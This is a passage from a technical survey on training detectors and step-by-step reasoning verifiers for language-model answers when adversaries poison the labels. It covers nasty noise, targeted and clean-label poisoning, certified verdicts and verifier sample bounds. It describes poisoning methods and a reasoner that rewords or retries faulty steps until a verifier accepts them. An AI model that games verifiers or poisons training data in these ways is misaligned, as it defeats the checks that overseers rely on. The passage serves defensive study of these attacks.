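Because the loss is linear, Blanc can use von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. Here, one player picks a detector, and the other picks a candidate for which it fails. If the first player can always find a detector that passes on average when they know the random mixture of candidates in advance, the theorem implies that a single randomized detector passes for every candidate.

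Responding to a known mixture is easy because the learner can treat each answer separately. Suppose that 60% of the mixture would call a certain answer "incorrect", and let r be the probability that the detector does so. If the label is "incorrect", 60% of the candidates agree with it and 40% contradict it, so the test requires 0.6(1 − r) ≤ 0.2, or r ≥ 0.67. If the label is "correct", the test requires 0.4r ≤ 0.3, or r ≤ 0.75. Any r between 0.67 and 0.75 works for both labels. The detector would therefore fail for one of the labels if it matched the mixture's 60% (r = 0.6) or always followed the majority (r = 1).

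Blanc gets probabilities in the right range by drawing seven candidates from the mixture and taking a majority vote, except that with probability 3/19 the detector follows a single candidate instead. In the 60% case, this gives r ≈ 0.69. Votes of fewer than seven don't favour the majority strongly enough when the mixture is almost evenly split. Keeping the vote small limits the sample size needed, because votes of seven have a VC dimension of at most a constant multiple of d.

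The minimax theorem shows that a suitable detector exists but not how to find it. The learner builds one in rounds, as Blanc's learner for flipped labels does. In each round, it uses weighted ERM to find the candidate for which the test fails worst, then adds that candidate to the mixture. The weights differ from those in Blanc's learner. An example has a weight of 1 if the detector always agrees with its label, rising to 3 if the detector always contradicts it.

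### What nasty noise adds

The same learner has an error of at most 3η/2 under nasty noise. If the adversary replaces 1,000 of 10,000 examples, the detector makes at most 500 expected mistakes on the 9,000 original examples that remain. It may also be wrong about all 1,000 examples that the adversary removed, for a total of at most 1,500 expected mistakes.

To see why no learner can improve on this without knowing the distribution of answers, suppose two stock replies, A and B, each make up 10% of the answers. The other 80% come from a large set of equally rare answers, and H is so rich that knowing the verdict on one answer doesn't help predict the verdict on another. The adversary removes almost every copy of B. It leaves or inserts just enough copies, all with the wrong label, to make B look like one of the rare answers. It then uses the rest of its budget on copies of A with the wrong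 label.

The training data now contains A with evenly split labels and many rare answers with consistent ones. The learner can do no better on A than return each verdict half the time, which adds 5 percentage points to its error rate. The data gives no sign that the label on B is wrong, since nearly all the answers that look like B are labeled correctly, and this adds another 10 points.

### What trusted unlabelled answers are worth

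The attack on B fails if the learner knows how common each answer should be. B makes up 10% of real answers but has almost disappeared from the training data, so its few remaining labels are suspect. If the detector returns each verdict half the time for B, as it already does for A, its error falls from 15% to 10%, which equals η.

Blanc proves that a learner who knows the distribution can achieve error η + ε for every class of finite VC dimension. For each candidate detector, the learner estimates what share of the examples the adversary must have replaced if that candidate were perfect. In that case, every label that contradicts the candidate would be fake, and so would some of the answers in any group that is more common in the training data than in the known distribution. The learner then looks for a detector whose disagreement with each candidate is no larger than that candidate's estimate.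 For the perfect detector, the estimate can't exceed the adversary's real share of the data, apart from sampling error, so the chosen detector's true error is at most about η.

A clean random sample of unlabelled answers can replace a full description of the distribution. A developer who runs the chatbot already has such a sample in its logs, which outsiders can't edit. Researchers usually add unlabelled data because it is cheaper than labelled data, but here it also lowers the error floor, which no number of extra reports from the form could do. In the running example, it raises the tolerable rate of nasty noise from 3.3% to 5%.

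However, the sample of unlabelled answers has to be large. Its size is proportional to d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 20 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, that is about 2 billion unlabelled answers, compared with 200,000 labelled ones. The method also searches by brute force, and Blanc leaves open whether a learner can reach η efficiently with calls to ERM.

The mix of answers in the logs must also match the mix in honest reports. If users mostly report answers that annoyed them, those answers will be more common on the form than in the logs even when nobody is cheating, and the learner will treat the difference as tampering. The developer could avoid this by asking users for verdicts on randomly chosen answers.

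### Why the best detector depends on the adversary

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the best deterministic method against malicious noise, nasty noise and label flips, but Blanc proves that no randomized method is optimal against both malicious noise and label flips.

Suppose that 600 of 10,000 training examples are copies of one reply, with 400 labelled "incorrect" and 200 labelled "correct". There are two ways to explain this:

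- The reply is incorrect, and a malicious adversary with η = 2% added the 200 "correct" copies. The optimal guarantee then allows 100 expected mistakes on the 400 honest copies, so the detector must return "incorrect" at least 75% of the time.
- The reply is correct, and an adversary with η = 4% flipped 400 labels. The optimal guarantee then allows 400 expected mistakes on the 600 copies, so the detector must return "incorrect" at most 67% of the time.

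The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm given only the data can satisfy both requirements. A developer who doesn't know which adversary to expect can still use the malicious-noise learner. Its error under label flips is at most 3η/2, which is worse than the optimal η but better than ERM's 2η.

Blanc shows that a random choice among members of H can't always replace the vote against malicious noise either. Consider the earlier example of 20 answers and 20 detectors that each flag a different one. Suppose the one incorrect answer never occurs among the honest examples, while the other 19 are equally common. A malicious adversary with η = 5% submits the incorrect answer, labelled "correct". The learner then sees 20 equally common answers, all labelled "correct", and can't tell which one is incorrect.

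A detector drawn at random from H has a 95% chance of flagging one of the 19 honest answers, which gives an expected error of 5%. The optimal guarantee is about 2.6%. A vote of seven almost always returns "correct", and even with the 3-in-19 chance of following a single detector, its error is about 0.8%.

### Is nasty noise harder for fast algorithms?

With unlimited computing time, ERM keeps the error within a constant multiple of the noise rate η under either malicious or nasty noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* shows that the comparison for polynomial-time algorithms depends on whether they must work for every distribution of answers.

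If they do, the two models are nearly equivalent. The paper shows how to convert any fast learner with error τ under malicious noise into a fast learner with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same noise rate η. As in the earlier count, the learner has error τ on the share of examples that survive and may be wrong on all those the adversary removed. For η = 10% and τ = 5.6%, the formula gives 15%. Blanc's lower bound for nasty noise implies that no conversion can add less error in general.

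Making a learner more reliable was one difficulty in the proof. With clean data, a developer can train several detectors on separate batches and keep the one that does best on a held-out test set. But a nasty adversary sees the batches and the test set together, and can tailor its changes to make a bad detector look good. The paper gives a counterexample to this method and a more careful procedure that works but requires polynomially more examples.

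If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, the gap can be arbitrarily large when the learner only has to succeed on one fixed distribution. For any ratio, such as 100, there is a class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at η/100. This holds even though the answers are known in advance to be uniformly distributed. It doesn't contradict Blanc's result for known distributions, because his learner has no limit on its running time.

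The malicious-noise algorithm in this construction uses contradictions to infer something about what the adversary is doing. If the same answer appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples must be fake. A nasty adversary can avoid creating this contradiction by deleting the honest example before inserting the fake one.

Many algorithms don't use such clues. The paper defines a class of algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output doesn't change when the same answer is added twice, once with each label. ERM behaves this way because such a pair adds exactly one disagreement to every detector's count. For these algorithms, the gap between the two models is at most a factor of about two, even on a fixed distribution. If such an algorithm is fast and tolerates 4% malicious noise, there is also a fast learner that tolerates any rate of nasty noise below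 2%, with almost the same accuracy. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two can't be reduced.

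## Guarantees for a single verdict

An attacker may only want the detector to pass one answer, such as a false claim about a rival's product. The error limits for replaced examples apply to the average over all answers, so they can't rule out a mistake on that one.

### Instance-targeted poisoning

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary knows which answer the detector will have to judge and can choose all its changes to the training data to affect that one verdict. In the setup of *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025), a training sample and a target answer are drawn independently at random. The adversary sees both and changes up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner trains on the corrupted sample without knowing the target, then judges the target. The adversary can therefore make different changes for each target, whereas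 under nasty noise it makes one set of changes for all future answers.

Suppose all 20 features in the running example are warning signs, and each occurs without any of the others in 25 of 10,000 training answers, which accounts for the 500 errors. If an adversary relabels 13 of the 25 answers with feature 7 as "correct", ERM drops feature 7, because keeping it would cause 13 disagreements and dropping it causes 12. The detector's true error is then only 0.25%, but the same attack works for each of the other 19 features. An adversary who knows the target can therefore make the detector pass any error with 13 wrong labels, or 0.13% of the data.

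### Verdicts that carry a level

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, study detectors that give each verdict a level, expressed as a fraction of the training examples. The verdict is guaranteed to be correct if H contains the perfect detector and the adversary corrupted at most that fraction, even if every corruption was aimed at that verdict. A verdict with a negative level has no guarantee and counts as an abstention.

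To compute the level for an answer x, the learner takes the detectors in H that return "incorrect" for x and finds the fewest training labels that any of them contradicts. It then does the same for the detectors that return "correct". It returns the verdict with the smaller count, or abstains if the counts are equal. If the larger count is k, out of m training examples, the level is (k − 1)/m. The verdict can be wrong only if the perfect detector returns the opposite one. Every detector that does so contradicts at least k training labels, all of which would have to be corrupt.

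An ordinary ERM program can do both searches. Adding m + 1 copies of x with the label "incorrect" to the training set forces it to return a detector that classifies x as incorrect, since misclassifying the copies would add more training errors than misclassifying all the other examples.

### Counting labels for a threshold detector

In this example, a detector passes any answer whose score is below a threshold. Of the 10,000 training answers, the 9,500 with the lowest scores are correct and the other 500 are incorrect. A new answer x scores between the 9,700th and 9,701st lowest, so it is incorrect. Any threshold that passes x also passes the 200 incorrect answers ranked 9,501 to 9,700. The table shows what happens as an adversary relabels incorrect answers as "correct".

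| Errors relabelled "correct" | Fewest disagreements if x is flagged | Fewest disagreements if x is passed | Output for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 200 | "incorrect", level 1.99% |
| 50 (ranks 9,651–9,700) | 50 | 150 | "incorrect", level 1.49% |
| 100 (ranks 9,601–9,700) | 100 | 100 | abstains |
| 101 (ranks 9,601–9,701) | 101 | 100 | "correct", level 1.00% |

With the clean data in the first row, the verdict could be wrong only if at least 200 labels were wrong. The verdict in the last row is wrong, but this doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee covers at most 100 corrupt examples and that row has 101. The developer therefore needs an upper limit on the share of corrupt examples, and should treat any verdict whose level is below that limit as an abstention.

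Plain ERM gives the same wrong verdict in the last row, without a level. Its true error is about 2%, below the 5% bar.

### Which answers the guarantee can cover

In the example, 100 wrong labels are enough to force an abstention, half as many as one might expect from the level on clean data. Balcan and colleagues prove more generally that a verdict keeps a level of at least η under every attack with budget η exactly when every detector in H that differs from the perfect one on at most 2η of the training answers gives the same verdict. No other learner can protect more answers. If one of those detectors gives the opposite verdict, the adversary can hide which of the two is perfect by splitting the labels evenly on the training answers where they disagree, as with the stock reply.

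With a corruption budget of 1%, the threshold detector can't protect verdicts on answers within 200 ranks of the boundary. These make up about 2% of the correct answers but 40% of the errors. At 2.5%, half the base rate of errors, it can't protect any "incorrect" verdict, because a detector that always returns "correct" is within 2η of the perfect one. The same limit applies to any class that contains this constant detector.

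These limits assume the worst possible corruption, so the levels on a particular data set can be higher. Suppose the language-model judge in the running example supplies the labels, marking 808 correct answers "incorrect", and that these false alarms are spread evenly over the correct answers. A detector that passes an error j ranks above the boundary then has to disagree with 808 + j labels. If an audit of 1,000 labels puts the noise rate at 8.1%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, a cautious developer might assume the rate is at most 9.8%. Every error more than about 170 ranks above the boundary, or about 330 of the 500, then has a high enough level. The guarantee depends only on the 9.8% limit and on H containing the perfect detector, not on the false alarms being evenly spread.

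The developer can also estimate in advance which verdicts are protected. According to Balcan and colleagues, a verdict is protected against a budget of η if every detector that contradicts at most 3η of the received labels agrees on it. For linear detectors whose features are spread uniformly over a ball, they calculate that with nine features and 1% of the data poisoned, over 80% of verdicts are protected if the sample is large enough. The number of examples required is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where ε is the slack added to 2η.

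### Computing cost and flexible classes

The method runs ERM twice for every answer it judges, in effect retraining the detector each time. Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time alternative for linear detectors under malicious noise. It builds on the localization algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, and both require isotropic log-concave features and a boundary through the origin. With M features, the alternative leaves about η√M of answers without a guarantee, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, that is 1% when η is 0.1% and M is 100.

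If two detectors in its class fit all the training labels but disagree on x, the learner has to abstain. A class that can fit any pattern of labels, as large neural networks often can, therefore gives no guarantee outside the training set. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by adding a measure of complexity. For a given budget of poisoned examples, its learner returns a verdict and a complexity level, and the verdict is correct if the true rule is simpler than that level.

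In the threshold example, complexity could be the number of times the verdict switches as the score rises. If H now allows any number of switches, a detector can pass x and still fit every clean label, but it needs three switches: to "incorrect" at the true boundary, back to "correct" just below x, and to "incorrect" again just above it. The "incorrect" verdict on x is therefore guaranteed if the true rule has fewer than three switches and at most 199 examples are poisoned. For some measures of complexity, Blum and Saless also avoid retraining by storing partial results, so judging an answer takes much less time than training did.

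All these guarantees assume that the attacker changes only the training data. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends them to attackers who alter the answer being judged. Its learner returns a radius, and the verdict is correct if the alteration was smaller than that radius.

### The best possible error under targeting

When a developer needs a verdict on every answer, the detector can't abstain. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that in this case, if H contains a perfect detector, the lowest achievable error is proportional to ηd, where d is the VC dimension of H. An answer counts as an error if the adversary could have made the learner misjudge it.

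Unlike the untargeted floor of 2η, the floor for a single targeted answer depends on d. In the example with 20 warning features, each poisoned detector was wrong about only one group of 25 answers, but the adversary could target any of the 20 groups. The lower bound uses the same idea. Hanneke and colleagues take d answers that the class can label in every possible way, and give all but one of them a probability of η/2. Each of these rare answers usually appears at most ηn times among n training examples, so the adversary can rewrite every copy of the targeted one. Nothing in the remaining data helps the learner judge it. Randomized hypotheses lower the floor for flipped labels and malicious noise, but they can't remove this dependence on d.

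The error is provably at most 42ηd, and for small η the adversary can force an error of at least ηd/32. With d = 20, the upper bound is below the 5% bar only if η is under 0.006%, or six corrupt examples in 100,000. Because the lower bound is so much smaller, the true limit on η could be much higher.

### Partition and vote

The 42ηd guarantee comes from splitting the training data into separate groups, training a detector on each and taking a majority vote. Levine and Feizi had already proposed this method for neural networks in 2020, calling it deep partition aggregation. A corrupt example can affect only the detector trained on its own group, so the size of the majority determines how many corrupt examples the verdict is guaranteed to withstand. If 70 detectors vote 60 to 10, changing any 24 examples leaves at least 36 votes against 34. The certificate doesn't depend on how the individual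 detectors work, so it doesn't require searching through a class.

Hanneke and colleagues use about 7ηn groups of 1/(7η) examples each. On clean data, a good learner trained on that many examples has an error of at most 7ηd. Answers that more than a sixth of the detectors get wrong therefore make up at most 42ηd of the total. The adversary can corrupt at most another sixth of the groups, so at least two-thirds of the votes are right on all other answers.

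Small groups are a drawback when errors are rare. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.1%, there are 70 groups of about 143 examples. A feature that occurs in 25 of the 10,000 examples is missing from about 70% of the groups, so the detectors trained on those groups have no data on it. With five groups of 2,000, nearly every group would contain the feature, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only two corrupt examples.

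Balcan and colleagues point out that such certificates guarantee that a verdict is stable, meaning that the corruption didn't change it, but not that it is right. A detector that always returns "correct" is perfectly stable, for example. And if a faulty checker wrote most of the labels, a large majority may agree on the checker's mistake.

Other researchers have since developed versions that train on random subsamples instead of fixed groups. A separate method, randomized smoothing, also gives certificates against flipped labels.

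### When no detector in the class is perfect

Targeting does more damage if even the best detector in H makes mistakes. Suppose that a stock reply is incorrect in about half the conversations where it appears, and that the detector sees only the reply. Any verdict is wrong about half the time. Among 10,000 training copies, the number labelled "incorrect" typically differs from 5,000 by about 50 due to chance. An adversary who knows the truth about the target conversation can usually make the majority label wrong for that conversation by changing 100 labels. A detector that follows the majority is then wrong about 98% of the time instead of 50%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to have an error rate at least about twice the lowest in the class.

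The learner can do better by using randomness. If it draws 100 of the labels at random and follows their majority, only about one will be corrupt. That changes the outcome about 8% of the time, so the error rises from 50% to about 58%. For general classes, Chornomaz and colleagues pick a detector at random, strongly favouring those with low disagreement rates. They prove that the lowest achievable excess error over the best detector in H is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and η = 0.001%, that is 1.4% before constants, compared with 0.02% for ηd. The guarantee can hold even if the adversary sees the learner's random draws before choosing its changes.

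### Attacks with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, an adversary adds only correctly labelled examples and does harm through the choice of which ones to add, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, gives the example of a company that floods the internet with accurate, favourable articles about itself so that a model trained on them associates its brand with positive sentiment.

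Even correctly labeled examples can mislead a learner that has to guess how to classify answers that fall between the examples it has seen. Suppose that answers scoring above 62 are incorrect, and the learner puts its threshold midway between the highest score among correct answers, 60, and the lowest among incorrect ones, 64. It flags an answer that scores 62.5. If the attacker adds one correct answer with a score of 61.9, the threshold moves to 62.95 and the learner no longer flags the incorrect answer.

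A learner that may abstain can avoid this. It returns a verdict only if all the detectors consistent with the labels agree, so it abstains between 60 and 64. Adding correctly labeled examples can only narrow the range where the learner abstains. However many are added, they can't cause a wrong verdict, because correct labels never rule out the perfect detector.

The drawback is that the learner sometimes abstains. In 2023, Goel and colleagues studied how often this happens when an attacker can insert any number of its own answers into the stream. The learner finds out the true label after each answer. Mistakes count on every answer, but abstentions count only on honest ones. For thresholds, the cautious learner makes no mistakes. It can abstain on the i-th honest answer only if that answer is closer to the boundary than all earlier honest ones on its side, which happens with probability at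 most 2/i. Over 10,000 honest answers, this adds up to at most about 20 abstentions on average.

This rule can fail for richer classes. If the errors lie in an unknown middle range of scores, that range could fall between any two scores seen so far, so the learner abstains on every new score until the first error appears. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, therefore allow a few mistakes. Their learner measures how varied the remaining detectors are and abstains if much of that variety would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more variety, so each mistake removes a fixed share of it.

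If the learner knows the distribution of honest answers, it makes at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two honest answers in expectation. For d = 20 and a million rounds, that is at most 960 mistakes. If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the attacker fixes its insertions in advance, the best possible trade-off is about Tᵃ mistakes against dT¹⁻ᵃ abstentions, for any a from 0 up to 1. With a = 1/2 and the same d and T, that is about 1,000 mistakes and 20,000 abstentions, ignoring constants.

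### Correctly selected labels that are also noisy

The cautious rule needs every label to be right, because one wrong label can make it eliminate the perfect detector. Heinzler's master's thesis extends the analysis to a clean-label attacker combined with random classification noise, which flips the labels of honest and inserted answers at the same rate η. Her learner collects a batch of 16 ln T/(1 − 2η)² labels from the middle of the disputed range before discarding any thresholds. It then discards only those that do much worse than the best one.

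For thresholds, the learner makes at most one more mistake in expectation than the perfect detector, with both measured against the noisy labels. The number of abstentions grows as (ln T)² instead of ln T, but the constants are large. At η = 10% and a million honest answers, Heinzler's bound allows about 28,000 abstentions, compared with about 29 when the labels are clean. At 10,000 answers, it allows abstentions on more than half. The learner also has to know the noise rate and the distribution of scores. Heinzler leaves the question open for richer classes, because noise makes it harder to tell when a detector can safely be discarded.

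## Verifiers of step-by-step reasoning

When solving a hard problem, a language model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. A detector for traces has to decide whether the reasoning goes wrong and, if so, where. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked out how much data it takes to learn such a detector, which they call a verifier.

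A verifier takes a problem and the first few steps of a trace, and returns "yes" if the last of those steps follows from what came before. To check a whole trace, a developer runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The verifier accepts the trace if every output is "yes". Otherwise, the first "no" marks the first faulty step, and later outputs don't count. The verifier checks only whether steps are valid, so it can accept a trace whose steps are true but useless.

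The class H from the running example also applies to traces. Each verifier has a list of warning features and rejects the first step that has one of them, so H still has 2²⁰ members. The main theorems assume that H contains a perfect verifier and that every label is right. A verifier is sound if it accepts no faulty traces, and complete if it rejects no correct ones.

### Random traces with the first fault marked

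In simple verification, the learner trains on random traces, some correct and some faulty. An expert has marked the first faulty step in each faulty trace. The learner runs ERM, which here means picking any verifier that fits all the labels. The verifier errs on a new trace if it rejects a step too early or misses the first fault.

For a finite class H of verifiers, (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) traces are enough, the same number as for single verdicts on clean data. With a million verifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,682 traces, regardless of their length.

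For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the bound is proportional to (d log T + log(1/δ))/ε, where T is the maximum number of steps. The factor log T appears because m traces contain up to mT points at which the verifier must return an output. A class of dimension d can produce at most (emT/d)^d output patterns on that many points, and the sample size depends on the logarithm of this number. Going from 20 steps to 400 only doubles log T.

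Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, study the same factor for programs that write the steps, again with clean data. They cite a proof that some classes need the factor if the learner returns a single predictor that fits the data. They remove it by training several predictors on random resamples and taking a majority vote at each step. A single predictor has to be right at all T steps, but the vote only needs most predictors to be right at each step, and these can be different predictors each time. For 20 steps and δ = 0.05, ten predictors are enough. Their theorem doesn't cover verifiers.

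### A reasoner that tries again

The simple guarantee holds only for traces from the training distribution. Suppose a verifier rejects step 6 of a trace, and the reasoner (the program that wrote the trace) rewrites that step and resubmits until the verifier accepts. Repetition alone can get a faulty trace accepted. If the verifier accepts 1% of faulty traces and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 faulty attempts.

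The rewritten traces may also look unlike anything in the training data. Suppose every training trace with a division by zero contains the phrase "cancel the common factor", and the verifier has learned to reject any trace containing it. The verifier makes no mistakes on the training distribution, but a reasoner that rewords the step can get the same division by zero accepted. More traces from the original distribution won't fix this, because the reasoner changes its traces in response to the verifier's feedback.

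*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that when a verifier guides a model as it writes, generation can amplify the verifier's errors. The paper also shows that backtracking, which means occasionally deleting text already written, can limit the damage.

### All the correct solutions to each problem

Trustable verification is a stronger goal. Problems still come from a fixed distribution, but for most of them the verifier must be right about every possible trace. For each training problem, a trusted source called the gold-standard reasoner supplies all the correct traces, of which there are at most k. The set of possible steps, Σ, must be finite.

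The learner arranges the correct traces for a problem in a tree, with the problem at the root. At each point in the tree, it creates a faulty example from every possible step that doesn't continue a correct trace. It then runs ERM on the correct and faulty examples. Every faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and the training data include a faulty example for that step. A verifier that fits all the examples for a problem is therefore right about every trace for it.

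For a finite class, the sample size is again (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)), but each sample is now a problem. With 1,686 problems, the running class yields, with 95% confidence, a verifier that makes no mistakes on 99% of new problems. On those problems, a reasoner can retry any number of times without getting a faulty trace accepted. For infinite classes, log T becomes log(kT|Σ|). With one correct solution (k = 1) of 20 steps (T = 20) and 1,000 possible steps (|Σ| = 1,000), a single problem produces 20,000 examples, and the natural logarithm rises from 3.0 to 9.9. If the steps are sentences, the logarithm is still finite, but there are too many wrong steps to write out.

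If each problem has one correct trace of 20 steps, with 1,000 possibilities for each step, a developer can find the solution by trying possibilities at each step until the verifier accepts one. Learning this kind of verifier is therefore equivalent to learning to solve the problems when there are few possible steps. The verifier also rejects valid solutions that the gold-standard reasoner doesn't produce.

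### One random correct solution to each problem

Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. In the third version of the framework, the learner gets one random correct trace for each training problem and no faulty traces. ERM is useless here because a verifier that accepts everything fits the data.

Balcan and colleagues instead keep every verifier in H that accepts all the training traces. The learner accepts a new trace only if all the remaining verifiers accept it. The perfect verifier is one of them, so the learner never accepts a faulty trace, on any problem. The price is false alarms. To accept at least a share 1 − ρ of the correct traces on all but a fraction ε of problems, it is enough to have

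m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ρε).

The number of traces the formula gives grows with |H| rather than with its logarithm. For an arbitrary class of 2²⁰ verifiers, with ρ = 10%, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that number is 727 million.

Some classes need a number of traces proportional to |H|. Suppose all possible traces fall into |H| groups, one of which is faulty, and each verifier rejects a different group. A correct trace then rules out only its own group as the faulty one. After |H|/4 traces, at least three quarters of the groups have not been ruled out. A learner that accepts half of the correct traces has to accept many of these groups without having seen a trace from them, and the faulty group is among them with probability at least one third.

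The learner needs far fewer traces if H is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two verifiers in H, the verifier that accepts only what both accept is also in H. The lists of warning features have this property, since merging two lists gives another list. The learner starts with all 20 features on its list and crosses off each one that occurs in a correct trace. The number of traces it needs is then proportional to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(ρε), or about 17,000 ignoring constants.

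Allowing a few missed errors can also reduce false alarms. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that judges reasoning traces one at a time, including retries, after which an expert reveals the first faulty step. If the verifier must never miss an error, it can be forced to raise more than a million false alarms for some classes of 2²⁰ candidate verifiers. If it may miss one error, it makes at most 1,447 mistakes in total. If both kinds of mistake count equally, a majority vote of the candidates not yet ruled out makes at most 20. These bounds also assume that the class contains a perfect verifier and that the feedback is correct. The paper leaves noisy human feedback as an open question.

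### When no verifier fits the data

An appendix to the 2025 paper drops the assumption that H contains a perfect verifier. For simple verification, ERM then returns a verifier whose loss is within ε of the lowest in H, given a number of traces proportional to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε². For the running class at ε = 0.01, that is 351,000 traces, the same number as for single verdicts with adversarial labels.

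This theorem holds for any labels, including wrong ones, but it measures loss against those labels. When nothing else is known about the labeling mistakes, the true error can reach the 2η bound for ERM, where η is now the share of traces with a wrong label.

The appendix also covers trustable verification with all the correct traces, but it still assumes the gold-standard traces are correct. The result no longer gives near-certainty about most problems. If the best verifier in H is flawed on 3% of problems, the learned one may be flawed on 4%, and a reasoner that keeps trying may find a faulty trace that passes. There is no corresponding result for learning from one random correct trace.

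### Small errors at each step

The framework needs a correct label for the whole trace, and a long trace gives a labeller many chances to make a mistake. If a labeller has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging every step of a 20-step trace correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82% (a deduction, not a result from the paper).

| Chance of misjudging a step | All right, 5 steps | All right, 20 steps | All right, 50 steps |
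|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 8.3% | 65% | 18% | 1% |

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 traces are faulty and every trace has 20 steps. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, about 1,730 of the 9,500 correct traces get at least one false alarm, so only about 22% of the traces marked faulty are actually faulty.

The 8.3% row comes from medical data in *MedPRMBench* (2026), where two physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 step labels before later checks. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong about 8.3% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because both started from the same machine-made annotation and may both have accepted its mistakes.

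Independent labeling mistakes don't by themselves create an error floor, because the perfect verifier still disagrees with the labels least often, and ERM can find it with enough data. On a correct 20-step trace, the perfect verifier matches the label 82% of the time, while a verifier that rejects some particular step matches it at most 1% of the time. A similar gap exists for faulty traces. ERM can find the perfect verifier this way for traces of up to about 458 steps. If the labels give only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole trace, ERM fails from 69 steps on, because most correct traces are then mislabeled as faulty and ERM learns to reject them.

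If the mistakes follow a pattern that the learner doesn't know, the worst-case limit for ERM at a 5% base rate is 2.5% wrong labels. Staying below that limit on 20-step traces means misjudging fewer than about one step in 790 if mistakes are independent across steps. Mistakes that cluster in a few traces affect fewer labels, so a 1% error rate per step could affect as few as 1% of traces.

Experts also find it hard to agree on where an error begins. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators examined 18 solutions to physics problems. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact first false step. The error's location, which simple verification needs, is therefore much less reliable than the verdict.

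Errors can accumulate in the traces as well as in the labels. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) analyses a model that computes a parity step by step, with a small chance of flipping each bit it writes. A flipped bit affects later steps, so the effective noise can be much larger than the noise at a single step.

### One faulty trace among the correct ones

A further deduction is that learning from one random correct trace per problem is far more fragile than ERM. If a single faulty trace is labeled correct, the learner discards the perfect verifier, as the cautious rule for clean-label attacks does after one wrong label. The proof of soundness then no longer holds. If no verifier in H accepts all the training traces, the learner has no verifiers left with which to reject a trace, so it accepts everything.

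In the running class, a faulty trace that has feature 7 and is mislabeled as correct makes the learner remove feature 7 from its list of warning signs. The learner then accepts every trace whose only warning sign is feature 7. Later examples cannot restore the feature, because correct traces only remove features. But ERM counts contradictions, so in the earlier poisoning example it dropped feature 7 only after 13 of 25 labels were wrong.

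More data makes the problem worse. Suppose 0.1% of the supposedly correct traces are faulty, each with one of the 20 features, chosen at random. A sample of 17,000 traces then contains about 17 faulty traces, which together remove about 12 features. The learner then misses more than half of all errors, and with enough data it accepts every trace.

A labeller does less harm by leaving out correct traces than by including incorrect ones. If the omissions are random, the learner just needs more data. If the labeller always leaves out the same kind of correct trace, the learner may keep rejecting that kind, but it stays sound.

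If a developer collects examples of correct reasoning by keeping traces that reach the right final answer, many of them will contain errors. In Yeadon and colleagues' final data set, 24 of the 154 traces with a correct answer (16%) contained a reasoning error. At that rate, a random sample of 20 such traces has about a 3% chance of being free of errors. Their questions were unusually hard, so the share of faulty traces may be lower elsewhere.

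The obvious fix is to discard a verifier only after it has rejected more than a small share r of the training traces, much as Heinzler's learner waits for a batch of labels before ruling out a threshold. If r is safely above the share of faulty traces, the perfect verifier is kept. But verifiers that wrongly reject up to a share r of the correct traces are also kept, and a rejection by any one of them is enough to reject a trace. With 20 features and r = 0.1%, the remaining verifiers together reject at most about 2% of the correct traces. With an arbitrary class of a million verifiers, they could reject every correct trace.

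### Learning from weak step labels

Expert step labels are expensive, so developers often generate them automatically. In a common method, a language model continues the solution several times from a given step. According to *SCAN* (2025), the step gets the label "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer. The label therefore depends on the continuations as well as the step.

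Labeling a reasoning step by whether a model's continuations from it reach the right answer produces both kinds of label error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a model can repair a faulty step later and still reach the right answer, so the faulty step is labeled correct. A correct step is labeled faulty if the model goes wrong afterwards. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) concludes that the label noise depends on the model that writes the continuations, and proposes correcting labels both before and during training.

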